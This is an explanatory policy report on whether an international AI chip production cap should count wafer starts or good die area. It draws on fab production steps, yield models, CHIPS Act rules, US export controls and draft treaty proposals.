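# Wafer Starts or Good Die Area as the Unit of an AI Chip Production Cap

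## From blank wafer to working AI chip

An AI chip production cap is a limit, agreed between states, on how many AI chips each may make in a given period. AI chips, such as those in Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend families, are the processors that train and run large AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, so limiting their supply is one way to restrain AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let an executive council limit the total annual production of AI chips, but it leaves the definition of an AI chip to a future annex.

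Whoever writes that annex must choose a unit more specific than "chip". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in its 2026 study of Huawei that people use the word for both a single piece of silicon and the complete packaged device. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting pieces of silicon, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

A treaty could instead cap the silicon that enters a factory or the silicon that leaves it. The first cap would count wafer starts, where one start is a blank silicon disc released into an advanced production line. The second would measure good die area, which is the number of pieces of silicon that pass their electrical test multiplied by the area of each. The better choice depends on how much silicon the factory loses in between and on what an inspector could confirm.

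### In the fab

A modern wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of 70,686 square millimetres. The factory, or fab, quotes its capacity in wafer starts per month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calls the estimate conservative. Those lines make phone processors as well as Ascend AI chips, so their total wafer starts include wafers for non-AI chips.

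Wafers travel in lots of 25, in a closed container that an overhead rail carries from machine to machine. An advanced process has 600 to 1,000 or more steps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The machines deposit a film, project part of the circuit onto it through a mask, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, clean the surface, and repeat the cycle for the next layer. SMIC's 7nm-class processes, N+2 and N+3, do this without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the short-wavelength printing method that US export controls keep out of China. The fab must therefore form the finest patterns in several passes, which adds steps and time.

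Some wafers are scrapped before they are finished. A robot may damage one, or a machine may run the wrong recipe or skip a step. Inspections during processing catch some of these problems. Another check comes just before the wafer leaves the fab, when a tester measures a special pattern printed alongside the circuits (Leachman 2014, *Yield Modeling and Analysis*). Wafers that pass are called finished wafers, and the line yield is the share of started wafers that become finished wafers. If a fab scraps one wafer from a lot of 25, its line yield for that lot is 96 percent.

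### From finished wafer to chip

A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits called dies. The gross dies per wafer is the number of complete dies that fit on the wafer, whether or not they work. The fab can calculate it before production starts from the dimensions of the die and the wafer. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses dies of about 665 square millimetres. Roughly 80 fit on a wafer, fewer than the 106 given by dividing the wafer's area by the die's, because rectangles can't completely fill a circle.

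At wafer sort, a machine touches fine probes to every die while the wafer is still whole, runs test patterns through it and assigns it a bin, or grade. This test gives the first count of good dies. The share of die sites on finished wafers that pass is the die yield, which engineers usually shorten to "yield". Many failures come from tiny defects, such as a particle that shorts two wires, and a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. Other failures have different causes. Leachman explains that films often come out uneven near the rim of the wafer and ruin dies there in large numbers. Makers can still sell some imperfect dies by switching off the broken part, a practice called die harvesting.

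This step also determines the good die area. If 40 of the 80 Ascend dies pass, the wafer has yielded 26,600 square millimetres of good die area, or 38 percent of its total area.

A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. A company can store good dies in a die bank and package them later. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei, in violation of US export controls, obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors, and that Huawei relied on this die bank through 2024 and 2025.

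Packaging joins the logic dies, which do the computing, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. In an Nvidia film transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), the packaging plant attaches 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks to a single interposer wafer, which makes 16 chips with two dies and eight stacks each. The memory and interposers are made from separate wafers on other production lines, and neither of the two units includes them.

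The last step is final test, in which Nvidia's contractor runs each packaged Blackwell in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours. The share of assembled packages that survive packaging and final test is the package yield. Epoch AI assumes a package yield of 80 percent when it estimates how much memory Huawei's past production used. A failure at this stage can waste good dies and good memory. WikiChip counts losses from assembly separately from losses in burn-in, the heated stress test, and multiplies the yields of all the steps to get the overall yield.

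The table follows one lot of 25 wafers through to working chips. The die size and package yield come from Epoch AI. The line yield and die yield are round numbers chosen for illustration and don't come from a real factory.

| Step | What someone can count there | Illustrative lot |
|---|---|---|
| Release into the line | Wafer starts | 25 wafers |
| End of patterning | Finished wafers, at 96% line yield | 24 wafers |
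| End of patterning | Gross dies, at 80 per wafer | 1,920 dies |
| Wafer sort | Good dies, at 50% die yield | 960 dies |
| Wafer sort | Good die area, at 665 mm² per die | 638,400 mm² |
| Packaging | Assembled packages, two dies each | 480 packages |
| Final test | Working chips, at 80% package yield | 384 chips |

The same lot can be measured as 25 wafer starts, 638,400 square millimetres of good die area or 384 chips, but only the number of wafer starts is certain on the day the wafers go in.

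Neither unit covers the last row of the table. Good die area is measured at wafer sort, and a good die still needs memory to become an AI chip. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough silicon in 2025 for a million 910C chips and almost half a million of the older 910B, yet expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends from all sources, because it lacked the memory for more. Under a cap on good die area, a state could use up its allowance on dies that it lacks the memory to turn into AI chips.

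### The lag

This process takes months. In its model of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip that contains it. Epoch AI also assumes that published capacity figures describe the end of the year rather than its average. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of what Huawei can make in 2026 from Chinese high-bandwidth memory to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

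For logic wafers, which are the ones a cap would count, one can estimate the total time by adding the time in the fab to the time from finished wafer to shipped chip. A fab needs roughly a day to a day and a half for each mask layer. Before 7nm production began, Semiconductor Engineering forecast that 7nm chips made without extreme ultraviolet lithography would need 80 to 85 layers and 80 to 85 days. Epoch AI's methodology for its dataset of AI chip components puts the time from finished wafer to shipped chip at about ten weeks, with one to four weeks for wafer test and dicing, then about eight for packaging, assembly and final test. Adding twelve weeks in the fab gives about 22 weeks, or five months, the same as the assumption for memory.

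Other evidence is roughly consistent with this. Fabrication and packaging at TSMC take around four to six months, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. EMSNow, a trade news site, gives 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced wafer alone and up to 26 weeks for a finished chip. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes an actual production schedule, in which wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 chip enter TSMC's lines from early 2026 for a large rise in output in the second half of the year.

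None of these figures comes from SMIC. Its lines may well be slower, because wafers take longest when a process is new and every extra patterning pass adds another queue. Waiting between machines is the largest part of the total time, and it grows as the fab gets busier. Five months is a reasonable working figure for logic, but six would not be surprising on SMIC's lines.

The lag between starting a wafer and finishing it matters most when a cap takes effect. The number of wafers in a fab is the rate of starts multiplied by the time each wafer spends there. If SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month and each takes 80 to 85 days, about 160,000 are in progress at once. A cap on starts that begins on 1 January doesn't count any of these wafers, so they become chips in the months after the state has agreed to make fewer. A cap on good die area counts them when they reach wafer sort, but neither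 cap counts dies already stored in a die bank.

A start count gives earlier warning of a violation than an area count. A state that exceeds a cap on starts does so about five months before the extra chips exist, so other states have that long to respond. Good die area can't be counted until wafer sort, when only about two months of packaging and testing remain. An area count also misses finished wafers that nobody has tested, however many working dies they carry, while a start count includes them.

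### Why count silicon at all

Writers on AI agreements more often think in terms of computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes thresholds in total operations, operations per second, or total processing performance, another rating of a chip's processing capability. Such thresholds are useful for deciding which data centres to watch, but they are awkward for a factory because a die's speed, unlike its width, is not a fixed property of the silicon. Speed depends on the clock speed, which the maker can set after the die is finished, and on how many bits each number has. To compare Huawei and Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses 8-bit arithmetic for most of them but has to use 16-bit for the Ascend 910C, which has no native support for the 8-bit format. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on such choices for every new design, whereas they could measure a die's area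 with calipers.

Koopmanschap and Barten observe that only a handful of fabs in the world matter for AI chip production, and they judge that nobody could currently build a secret fab able to make frontier AI chips.

Packaged chips would be even simpler to count, but a cap of a million chips a year would allow more silicon every year because packages are growing. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 of 2026 and the Ascend 970 of 2028, while the manufacturing process behind them becomes only about 20 percent denser. Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A cap in wafers or square millimetres would limit the total silicon however large packages became.

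Neither unit measures computing performance. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Design widens the gap. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with two dies of at most about 850 square millimetres each, the largest size a lithography machine can print in one piece. The Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion with two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Nvidia therefore gets at least three times as much arithmetic out of each square millimetre. Two states with equal silicon allowances could end up with very unequal amounts of computing, and a state's computing would grow under a fixed allowance whenever its engineers improved its chip designs.

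## What existing and proposed limits count

US law already measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts, and US export rules use die area to help decide which chips need a licence. Neither rule limits how many AI chips a country makes. Two treaty proposals would, but they are much less specific about the unit.

### Two treaty proposals without a unit

Even among people who favour an international agreement on AI, only a minority propose capping chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight detailed proposals and found a cap in only two, although six would track chip production in some way.

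One of the two is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted. The last paragraph of its Article VI provides for the cap but contains no number and no mention of wafers, die area or operations per second. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, doesn't have to set a limit.

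The drafters set precise limits elsewhere. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to sit in a monitored facility. They could also use the second unit, the H100-equivalent, to cap production. It would suit the cap's purpose, which is to let states replace ageing chips and expand modestly without building a stockpile that would shorten the path to superintelligence after leaving the treaty. The danger of a stockpile depends more on its computing power than on how much silicon it contains. But nobody can count H100-equivalents on a blank wafer, so the parties would have to wait for finished chips.

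The drafters cite older arms treaties, which used different units, in support of numerical limits. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited warships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. Displacement is the closest of these units to die area because both measure the size of the finished object, regardless of how well its designers used that size.

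A cap on wafer starts would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of Article VI, which leaves parties free to trade non-AI advanced chips with one another. The drafters expect little disruption to other chipmaking because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But the packaging plant adds the memory about three months after the wafer starts, so an inspector at the start of production would have only the design to examine. An annex that capped wafer starts would need either a test for AI designs or a limit on all advanced wafers, including those for phone processors.

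The other proposal, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is for governments to define a high-performance AI chip by its compute density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark, then give quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. The quotas are modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled drugs and the production targets of the oil exporters' group OPEC. Both limit the product rather than the raw materials, so the quota would presumably be a number of chips. The paper doesn't specify whether a chip means a die or a package, or whether a large chip would use up more of the quota than a small one.

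But they would have chipmakers log every batch of wafers for inspectors. The limit would then be set in chips, while part of the evidence would be in wafers, and only the yield would connect the two. In the earlier illustrative example, a lot of 25 wafers becomes 384 working chips. If a fab logged that lot and declared 300 chips, either its yield was lower than expected or 84 chips were missing.

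### Wafer starts in the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chipmaking in the United States. Companies that take the money must not materially expand their chip factories in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years, and one that does may have to repay its whole award. To apply this condition, the Department of Commerce had to define a factory's production capacity, which it did in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule from its National Institute of Standards and Technology.

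According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule, a fab's capacity is measured in wafer starts per year and a packaging plant's in packages per year. An existing fab may grow by 5 percent over the ten years, or by 10 percent if it makes older "legacy" chips. Under the 5 percent limit, a hypothetical fab with a capacity of 480,000 wafer starts a year could add 24,000.

Capacity under the rule doesn't depend on yield. If the same fab raised its die yield from 40 to 60 percent, it would make 1.5 times as many good dies, but its capacity would still be 480,000.

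NIST first proposed counting wafer starts per month. Companies asked for an annual figure because a single month can be unusually high or low, and NIST agreed. The choice matters more for a treaty. Suppose a cap allows 360,000 advanced starts a year, and a state's lines can start 60,000 a month. The state could use its entire allowance in six months and leave the treaty in July without having exceeded the cap. A monthly limit of 30,000 would have held it to half as many wafers by then. Fab managers would dislike a monthly limit, but it protects better against the stockpiling that the draft treaty is meant to prevent.

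The CHIPS Act rule also depends on floor space. Companies objected that they routinely install better machines, which raises capacity a little without any construction. *Material expansion* (2023), the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore counts growth at an existing fab only when it results from an added cleanroom, production line or other physical space. NIST relied on cleanroom space because it is much easier to monitor than monthly wafer starts and, unlike them, doesn't ordinarily fluctuate. Under this definition, a company that fits faster machines into its existing cleanroom can start more wafers without counting as having expanded.

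This is some evidence against wafer starts, since the regulators who adopted the unit didn't want to rely on it alone. But fluctuation is mainly a problem for establishing a fab's capacity. A production cap would count the wafers a fab actually started, and a running total can accommodate monthly variation. NIST's other concern, ease of monitoring, applies to a production cap as well.

Companies told NIST that most fabs don't always run at their designed capacity, and that a new fab may run well below it. NIST responded by writing a baseline capacity into each company's agreement. A treaty that used the same unit would have to specify whether it counted the wafers a line could start or the wafers it did start. The published figures for SMIC are estimates of what its lines could start.

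Some products consist of wafers bonded on top of one another, so a fab that makes them finishes far fewer stacked wafers than the individual wafers it starts. At the companies' request, NIST made an exception for these fabs and counts their stacked wafers per year. If a treaty copied this exception, a maker that bonded logic wafers in pairs could start two wafers for every one that counted. An area count would also have to specify whether to include both layers or only the footprint.

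The first version of the rule also seemed to leave companies free to build new facilities, because NIST had defined expansion as growth at an existing one. The department corrected this in the Federal Register in December 2023.

One part of the rule does depend on the fab's output. A company may build new capacity for legacy chips in a country of concern if at least 85 percent of the output, by value, is ultimately used there. Companies replied that they sell to device makers and distributors, who may resell the chips several times, so tracing each chip to its final user would be difficult or impossible. One suggested comparing the number of units made in the country with the number shipped into it. NIST rejected this because the first buyer may put the chips into goods for another market. It expected companies to develop the tracking they lacked.

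A fab can count wafer starts from its own records, whereas the 85 percent test requires records from its customers' customers. Good die area is also an output, but it is much easier to trace because it is counted at wafer sort, before the die goes into a product.

### Die area in the export rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China based on the chips' performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips as the A800 and H800 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, dropped link speed and added die area.

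CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the calculation. It begins with total processing performance, a rating based on how many operations a chip can perform per second. Dividing that rating by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres gives its performance density:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ logic die area

A data-centre chip needs a regular licence for China if its total performance is at least 4,800, or if its total performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. According to CSET, officials probably included the second test to catch weaker chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. A threshold of 1,600 alone would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. The density requirement separates newer, more efficient chips from these.

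Adding silicon to a chip can make it easier to export under this rule, but would use up more of the allowance under a cap on good die area. A data-centre chip rated at 3,000 with 500 square millimetres of logic has a performance density of 6 and needs a regular licence. If its designer spreads the same performance over 600 square millimetres, the density drops to 5 and the chip moves into a tier with lighter controls.

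The rule is still a useful precedent because officials had to decide what counts as die area. They count the whole logic die, including the parts that store data, but exclude separate memory stacks and dies made with older, flat transistors (in practice, most processes before 16nm). A treaty annex could adopt these definitions almost unchanged. It would also have to define a good die, which an export rule doesn't need to do because companies export finished chips.

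CSET also points out that chipmakers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a rating taken in the fab may not match the finished chip.

Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, can't easily apply the density test. According to CSET, they lack the technology to check a customer's design file for performance or density, and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. The Bureau therefore gave them a cruder warning sign: a foundry must investigate further if a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

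A treaty could use a similar sign to identify AI wafers before production starts, but the foundry would need to know what the dies are for. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die of 400 square millimetres, about the size of each die in the Ascend 950, holds at most 45 billion transistors. One such die is below the threshold, but a package of two is well above it.

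Limits that use complicated units can be hard to understand. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the complaint in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but simplified the calculations.

### Limits on how much crosses a border

The density test determines which chips need a licence but does not cap their number. Two later rules did set caps. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of them, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have given most countries outside a group of close US partners a cumulative allocation of total computing power, set per company and per country. The Trump administration rescinded the rule later that year. A cap on computing power prevents buyers from getting around the limit with fewer but faster chips. It was also practical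 for exports because a finished chip has a known rating.

In January 2026 the Bureau allowed case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and this time it counted units. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. Nvidia could send China one H200 for every two it sold in the United States, and that limit would rise with US sales. Counting units works here because the rule compares each product only with itself. A unit cap covering every AI chip a country makes would either treat an H200 and a much smaller chip as equal or need a way to convert between them.

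The same rule limits the use of an input, foundry capacity, but doesn't set a number. The exporter must certify that making chips for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Nvidia doesn't own the fabs that make its chips, so it would be certifying how another company uses its production lines.

A US agreement with Taiwan, also from January 2026, links chips and capacity more directly. According to Pillsbury, Taiwanese companies building fabs in the United States may import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity there free of certain tariffs, or 1.5 times once the fab is complete. Officials will have to compare imported chips with a fab's capacity. If they measure that capacity in wafers, they will have to assume how many good dies a wafer produces.

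### Who holds the records

| Limit | What it counts | Input or output | Who holds the main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article VI | AI chips per year, undefined | Output | Left to an annex |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' quotas | High-performance chips, undefined | Output | Chipmakers, who report to a registry |
| CHIPS Act rule, fabs | Capacity in wafer starts per year | Input | The subsidised company, with a baseline in its agreement |
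| CHIPS Act rule, packaging plants | Capacity in packages per year | Output | The subsidised company, with a baseline in its agreement |
| 2023 density test | Performance per mm² of logic die | Output, with no limit on quantity | The chip's designer |
| 2025 country allocations | Total computing power | Output | Exporters and US licensing officials |
| January 2026 China limit | Chips shipped, relative to US shipments | Output | The exporter, who certifies them |

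US officials counted wafer starts when they wanted to limit what a fab could do, and finished chips or their performance when they wanted to limit trade. Each time, they chose a measure that the regulated company could report. Export limits rely on sellers having to apply for licences and on shipments crossing a border. When SMIC makes Ascend dies for Huawei and Huawei sells the chips within China, the sale generates no US licence application or customs record. A cap on Chinese production would therefore need records from inside the fab or the test floor.

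The CHIPS Act rule is the nearest precedent for a production cap, but its enforcement depends on a bargain that a treaty can't offer. Companies accept a recorded baseline and notify the government before a significant expansion because they want the subsidy and would have to repay it if caught breaking the rule. SMIC has received no CHIPS Act subsidy, so its baseline would have to come from a Chinese declaration that other states could check. Current public estimates of its capacity come from outside analysts.

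## How die size and defects set the good area on a wafer

Analysts estimate SMIC's capacity in wafers. To convert a wafer start into good die area, they need four more numbers:

good die area per wafer start = line yield × gross dies per wafer × die yield × die area

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors, multiplies yields in the same way. Line yield matters least here because it doesn't depend on die size. A fab that scraps 4 percent of its wafers loses about 4 percent of its good die area, whatever it is making. The number of dies and the die yield both depend heavily on die size, so two finished wafers from the same line can have very different good die areas.

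### Fitting dies on a round wafer

A common estimate of the gross dies per wafer is

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the die. The second term subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge. Its numerator, πd, is the circumference of the wafer, and its denominator, √(2S), is the diagonal of a square die. The formula therefore removes one die for every diagonal's length of rim.

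For the 665 mm² die of the Ascend 910C, the first term is 106.3 and the second is 25.8, which gives the 80 complete dies used earlier. They cover 53,200 mm², or 75 percent of the wafer. A wafer of 137 mm² phone processors loses more dies at the rim, about 57, but each one is small, so the remaining 459 cover 89 percent of the wafer. Even with no defects, a fab would get less usable silicon from a wafer of large dies than from a wafer of small ones.

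The formula is an approximation. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several versions with exact counts for dies of different areas and proportions, and gave coefficients that make them accurate enough to use. Fabs also lose some space to the lanes where the saw cuts and to a thin ring at the rim. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer were unusable, the count for the 910C die would drop from 80 to 76. Anyone with the wafer layout can settle such details by counting, but the die yield is much harder to establish from outside.

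### The Poisson model

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of dies pass for the Kirin 9020, Huawei's 137 mm² phone processor, and calculates that an 800 mm² die made with the same defect density would yield 12 percent. The 70 percent figure is not a measurement of SMIC's yield, but it is a convenient starting point for comparing die sizes.

The calculation rests on the Poisson model, the simplest account of how defects destroy dies. Suppose that killer defects land on a wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones, and that one is enough to ruin a die. If D is the defect density per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres, the average die receives AD defects. The yield is the probability that a die receives none:

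Y = exp(−AD)

Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan derive this in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* by treating a chip as a very large number of components, each with a tiny chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the number of faults per chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of zero faults is the exponential above.

Epoch AI's assumption of a 70 percent yield for the 1.37 cm² phone die means that 0.70 = exp(−1.37 × D), which gives a defect density D of 0.26 per square centimetre, or about 184 killer defects on a whole wafer. At that density, the 6.65 cm² 910C die has 6.65 × 0.26 = 1.73 defects on average, and its yield is exp(−1.73), or 18 percent. Some dies survive even though the wafer has more defects than dies, because other dies are hit three or four times.

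Under this model, doubling the area of a die squares its yield. A line that gets 70 percent at 137 mm² would get 49 percent at 274 mm² and 24 percent at 548 mm². Yield is also squared if a maker stacks one die on another of the same size without knowing whether either works. Huawei plans to stack logic in its Ascend chips from 2030. Epoch AI calculates that half of all two-die stacks would work if the dies were the size of the Kirin, but only about 1 percent if they were 800 mm² each.

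The table applies the Poisson model to three of Huawei's die sizes, all at a defect density of 0.26. The two larger dies are from its Ascend chips. The table is meant to illustrate the effect of die size, not to estimate what SMIC achieves.

| Die area | Gross dies | Area of complete dies | Die yield | Good dies | Good die area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 459 | 62,900 mm² | 70% | 321 | 44,000 mm² |
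| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 57,200 mm² | 35% | 51 | 20,200 mm² |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 53,200 mm² | 18% | 14 | 9,400 mm² |

With the same machines and cleanliness, one wafer can therefore yield 44,000 mm² of good silicon or 9,400 mm², an almost fivefold difference, depending on die size. Most of the difference comes from defects, which give the phone die an advantage of nearly 4 times, while the edge of the wafer gives it an advantage of about 1.2 times.

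Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 to improve yield. That chip depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. At a defect density of 0.26, the smaller die more than doubles the good area on a wafer. Each package also needs less silicon, so a wafer would supply enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs.

The result is very sensitive to defect density. The illustrative 25-wafer lot described earlier had a die yield of 50 percent at 665 mm², which would require a density of about 0.10 defects per cm².

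### When defects cluster

The Poisson model underestimates the yield of large dies. Bogdanov and colleagues trace this finding to 1964, when the engineer B. T. Murphy showed that the model did not always predict yields well. The model errs because defects tend to cluster. Boning, in *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, a 2008 lecture course at MIT, gives the example of a machine that occasionally spatters particles in one direction. Several particles may hit the same die, but together they ruin only that die, and the rest of the wafer has fewer defects than the average suggests.

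*Design Verification & Testing*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, illustrates the effect with two drawings of a wafer that holds 22 dies. Twelve dies are good when the defects are spread out, and 17 are good when the defects are bunched together.

Murphy solved this by letting the defect density vary and averaging the yield over all its possible values, which raises the predicted yield. Suppose half the wafers have a density of 0.13 and half have 0.39, for an average of 0.26. The 910C die would yield 42 percent on the cleaner wafers and 7 percent on the dirtier ones. The average yield is 25 percent, well above the 18 percent that the Poisson model gives for a uniform density of 0.26, because the cleaner wafers gain more yield than the dirtier ones lose.

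Murphy used a triangular distribution, in which the density is most often near its average and never more than twice as high. The formula that results is

Y = ((1 − exp(−AD)) / AD)²

and it gives 23 percent for the 910C die at an average density of 0.26. Another engineer, R. B. Seeds, assumed that low densities are the most common and high ones progressively rarer. That gives Y = 1/(1 + AD), or 37 percent for the same die.

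The argument for Seeds's distribution is that engineers work hard to remove defects, so a line should spend most of its time at low defect densities. One of Boning's students objected that the last few defects are the hardest to remove, so the curve ought to flatten out near zero. Boning replied that collecting enough data to settle the exact shape is difficult, and that the shape doesn't matter too much as long as the general trend is right. That answer is reasonable for an engineer who can check the model against the fab's test results, but less reassuring for an outsider who has none and must choose between 18 and 37 percent.

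Most engineers now use the negative binomial model, which has an adjustable term for clustering:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

Here α is the cluster parameter. A low value means defects are tightly bunched, and a very high value reduces the formula to the Poisson model. When α is 1, the formula becomes Seeds's. With α = 3, it gives a yield of 26 percent for the 910C die.

The US semiconductor industry adopted this model in its 1997 technology roadmap, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. It is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) calculates the number of working chips by multiplying the number of dies on a wafer by the negative binomial yield and rounding down, which is the same conversion a treaty would need.

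But the model's yield estimate depends heavily on α, which Bogdanov and colleagues put at roughly 0.3 to 7. At a density of 0.26, the 910C die would yield 56 percent if α were 0.3 and 21 percent if it were 7. They also say that clustering effectively disappears once α exceeds 4 or 5, so the Poisson model will do. That is only roughly true for a die this large, because the yield at α = 5 is 23 percent, a quarter more than the Poisson figure.

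A fab can estimate α from its own test results. *Negative binomial yield model parameter extraction using wafer probe bin map data* (1998) estimates it from wafer-sort maps of passing and failing dies, examining the dies singly and then in groups of two and three. If failures are clustered, a group of neighbouring dies is more likely to be entirely good than if the failures were scattered at random. Many wafers in that study had a higher α than the literature usually reported, which means less clustering and yields closer to the Poisson model.

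Changing the model also changes the defect density that an analyst infers. Someone who knows only that the phone die yields 70 percent has to work backwards, and Semiconductor Digest gives the formula:

D = (Y^(−1/α) − 1) × α/A

With α = 3, the phone die's yield implies a defect density of 0.28 instead of 0.26. The 910C die then yields 24 percent, and a wafer of them has 12,700 mm² of good silicon. The phone wafer still has 44,000 mm², which is 3.5 times as much instead of almost five times. With α = 1, the ratio would be about 2.5. The almost fivefold figure is near the top of the plausible range, but under any of these models, wafers that count equally toward a cap on wafer starts differ greatly in good area.

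Clustering also affects the reliability of the dies that pass. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* tested a model on data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors that had gone through a heated stress test. Good dies with many bad neighbours were more likely to fail early than those from clean areas of the wafer. Two wafers with the same good die area at wafer sort could therefore produce different numbers of chips that last.

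### Failures that don't depend on area

All these formulas describe random defects, which ruin a larger share of dies as die area increases. Dies also fail for reasons that have little to do with their size, which engineers call systematic failures. Boning gives the example of a layer slightly misaligned with the one beneath it, which can ruin many components at once. SMIC's lines may be especially prone to such failures, since each additional patterning pass is another chance to misalign the wafer.

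Other dies have no broken parts but run too slowly or perform poorly in some other way, which is called parametric failure. In Boning's breakdown of 100 chips from one process, only about 30 reached customers, and some of the rejects worked but ran below the minimum speed of 300 megahertz. A maker that lowered its minimum speed would have more good die area without changing the wafer, so a treaty that counts good dies has to define the specification they must meet.

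Engineers sometimes account for losses that don't depend on die area by multiplying the random-defect yield by a separate factor. If 10 percent of dies of any size fail for such reasons, the phone die needs a random-defect yield of 78 percent to reach 70 percent overall, which implies a defect density of 0.18 under the Poisson model. The 910C die would then yield 27 percent overall, compared with the 18 percent calculated earlier. An analyst who attributes every failed phone die to random defects will therefore underestimate the yield of large AI dies on the same line.

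A particle on the wafer is a defect only if it lands where it can join two wires or break one, and a small particle may fit harmlessly in the gap between wires. The critical area is the part of the die where a particle would ruin the die, and it depends on the layout and the size of the particle. *CATCH* (2025), another chip cost model, uses the critical area instead of the full area and multiplies the yields of the individual layers.

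This makes published defect densities hard to compare. If 60 percent of the phone die were critical area, the same 70 percent yield on the same production line would imply 0.43 defects per square centimetre of critical area, or 0.26 per square centimetre of the whole die. An analyst who put 0.43 into a formula that uses full die area would calculate a yield of 6 percent for the 910C die.

Some designs can also tolerate defects. Large chips devote much of their area to memory, and designers include spare memory cells to replace broken ones. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) estimates the yield of chips with spare parts by simulating random faults and checking whether the remaining parts still connect. A formula that treats every defect as fatal underestimates the yield of such chips, and of any die that the maker can sell with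 the broken part switched off.

### Differences between wafers and over time

Wafers from the same line yield different numbers of good dies, partly by chance. If a wafer has 80 dies and each has an 18 percent probability of being good, the average is about 14 good dies, but individual wafers would commonly have anywhere from 7 to 21. A random sample of 100 wafers would be much more informative, because its total would usually be within about 5 percent of the expected total.

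Real wafers vary more than that because their defect densities differ too. Bogdanov and colleagues model defect density as varying both between regions of a wafer and between wafers in a batch. Variation between wafers affects leading manufacturers as well as newcomers. *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covers a report that Intel had recently solved the problem on 18A, its most advanced process in production. PCWPlus' *Az Intel végre kijavította chipgyártásának egyik nagy hibáját* attributes the report to BlueFin Research Partners, a market research firm. Variation between wafers largely averages out over a state's annual total. It matters more to an inspector who tests a few wafers to estimate the whole fab's output, particularly if the fab chooses the wafers.

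Improvement over time doesn't average out, because defect density normally falls as a process matures and engineers find and remove the causes of defects. Boning says that fabs include this expected fall when they forecast the yield of future products, but don't usually expect the cluster parameter to change much.

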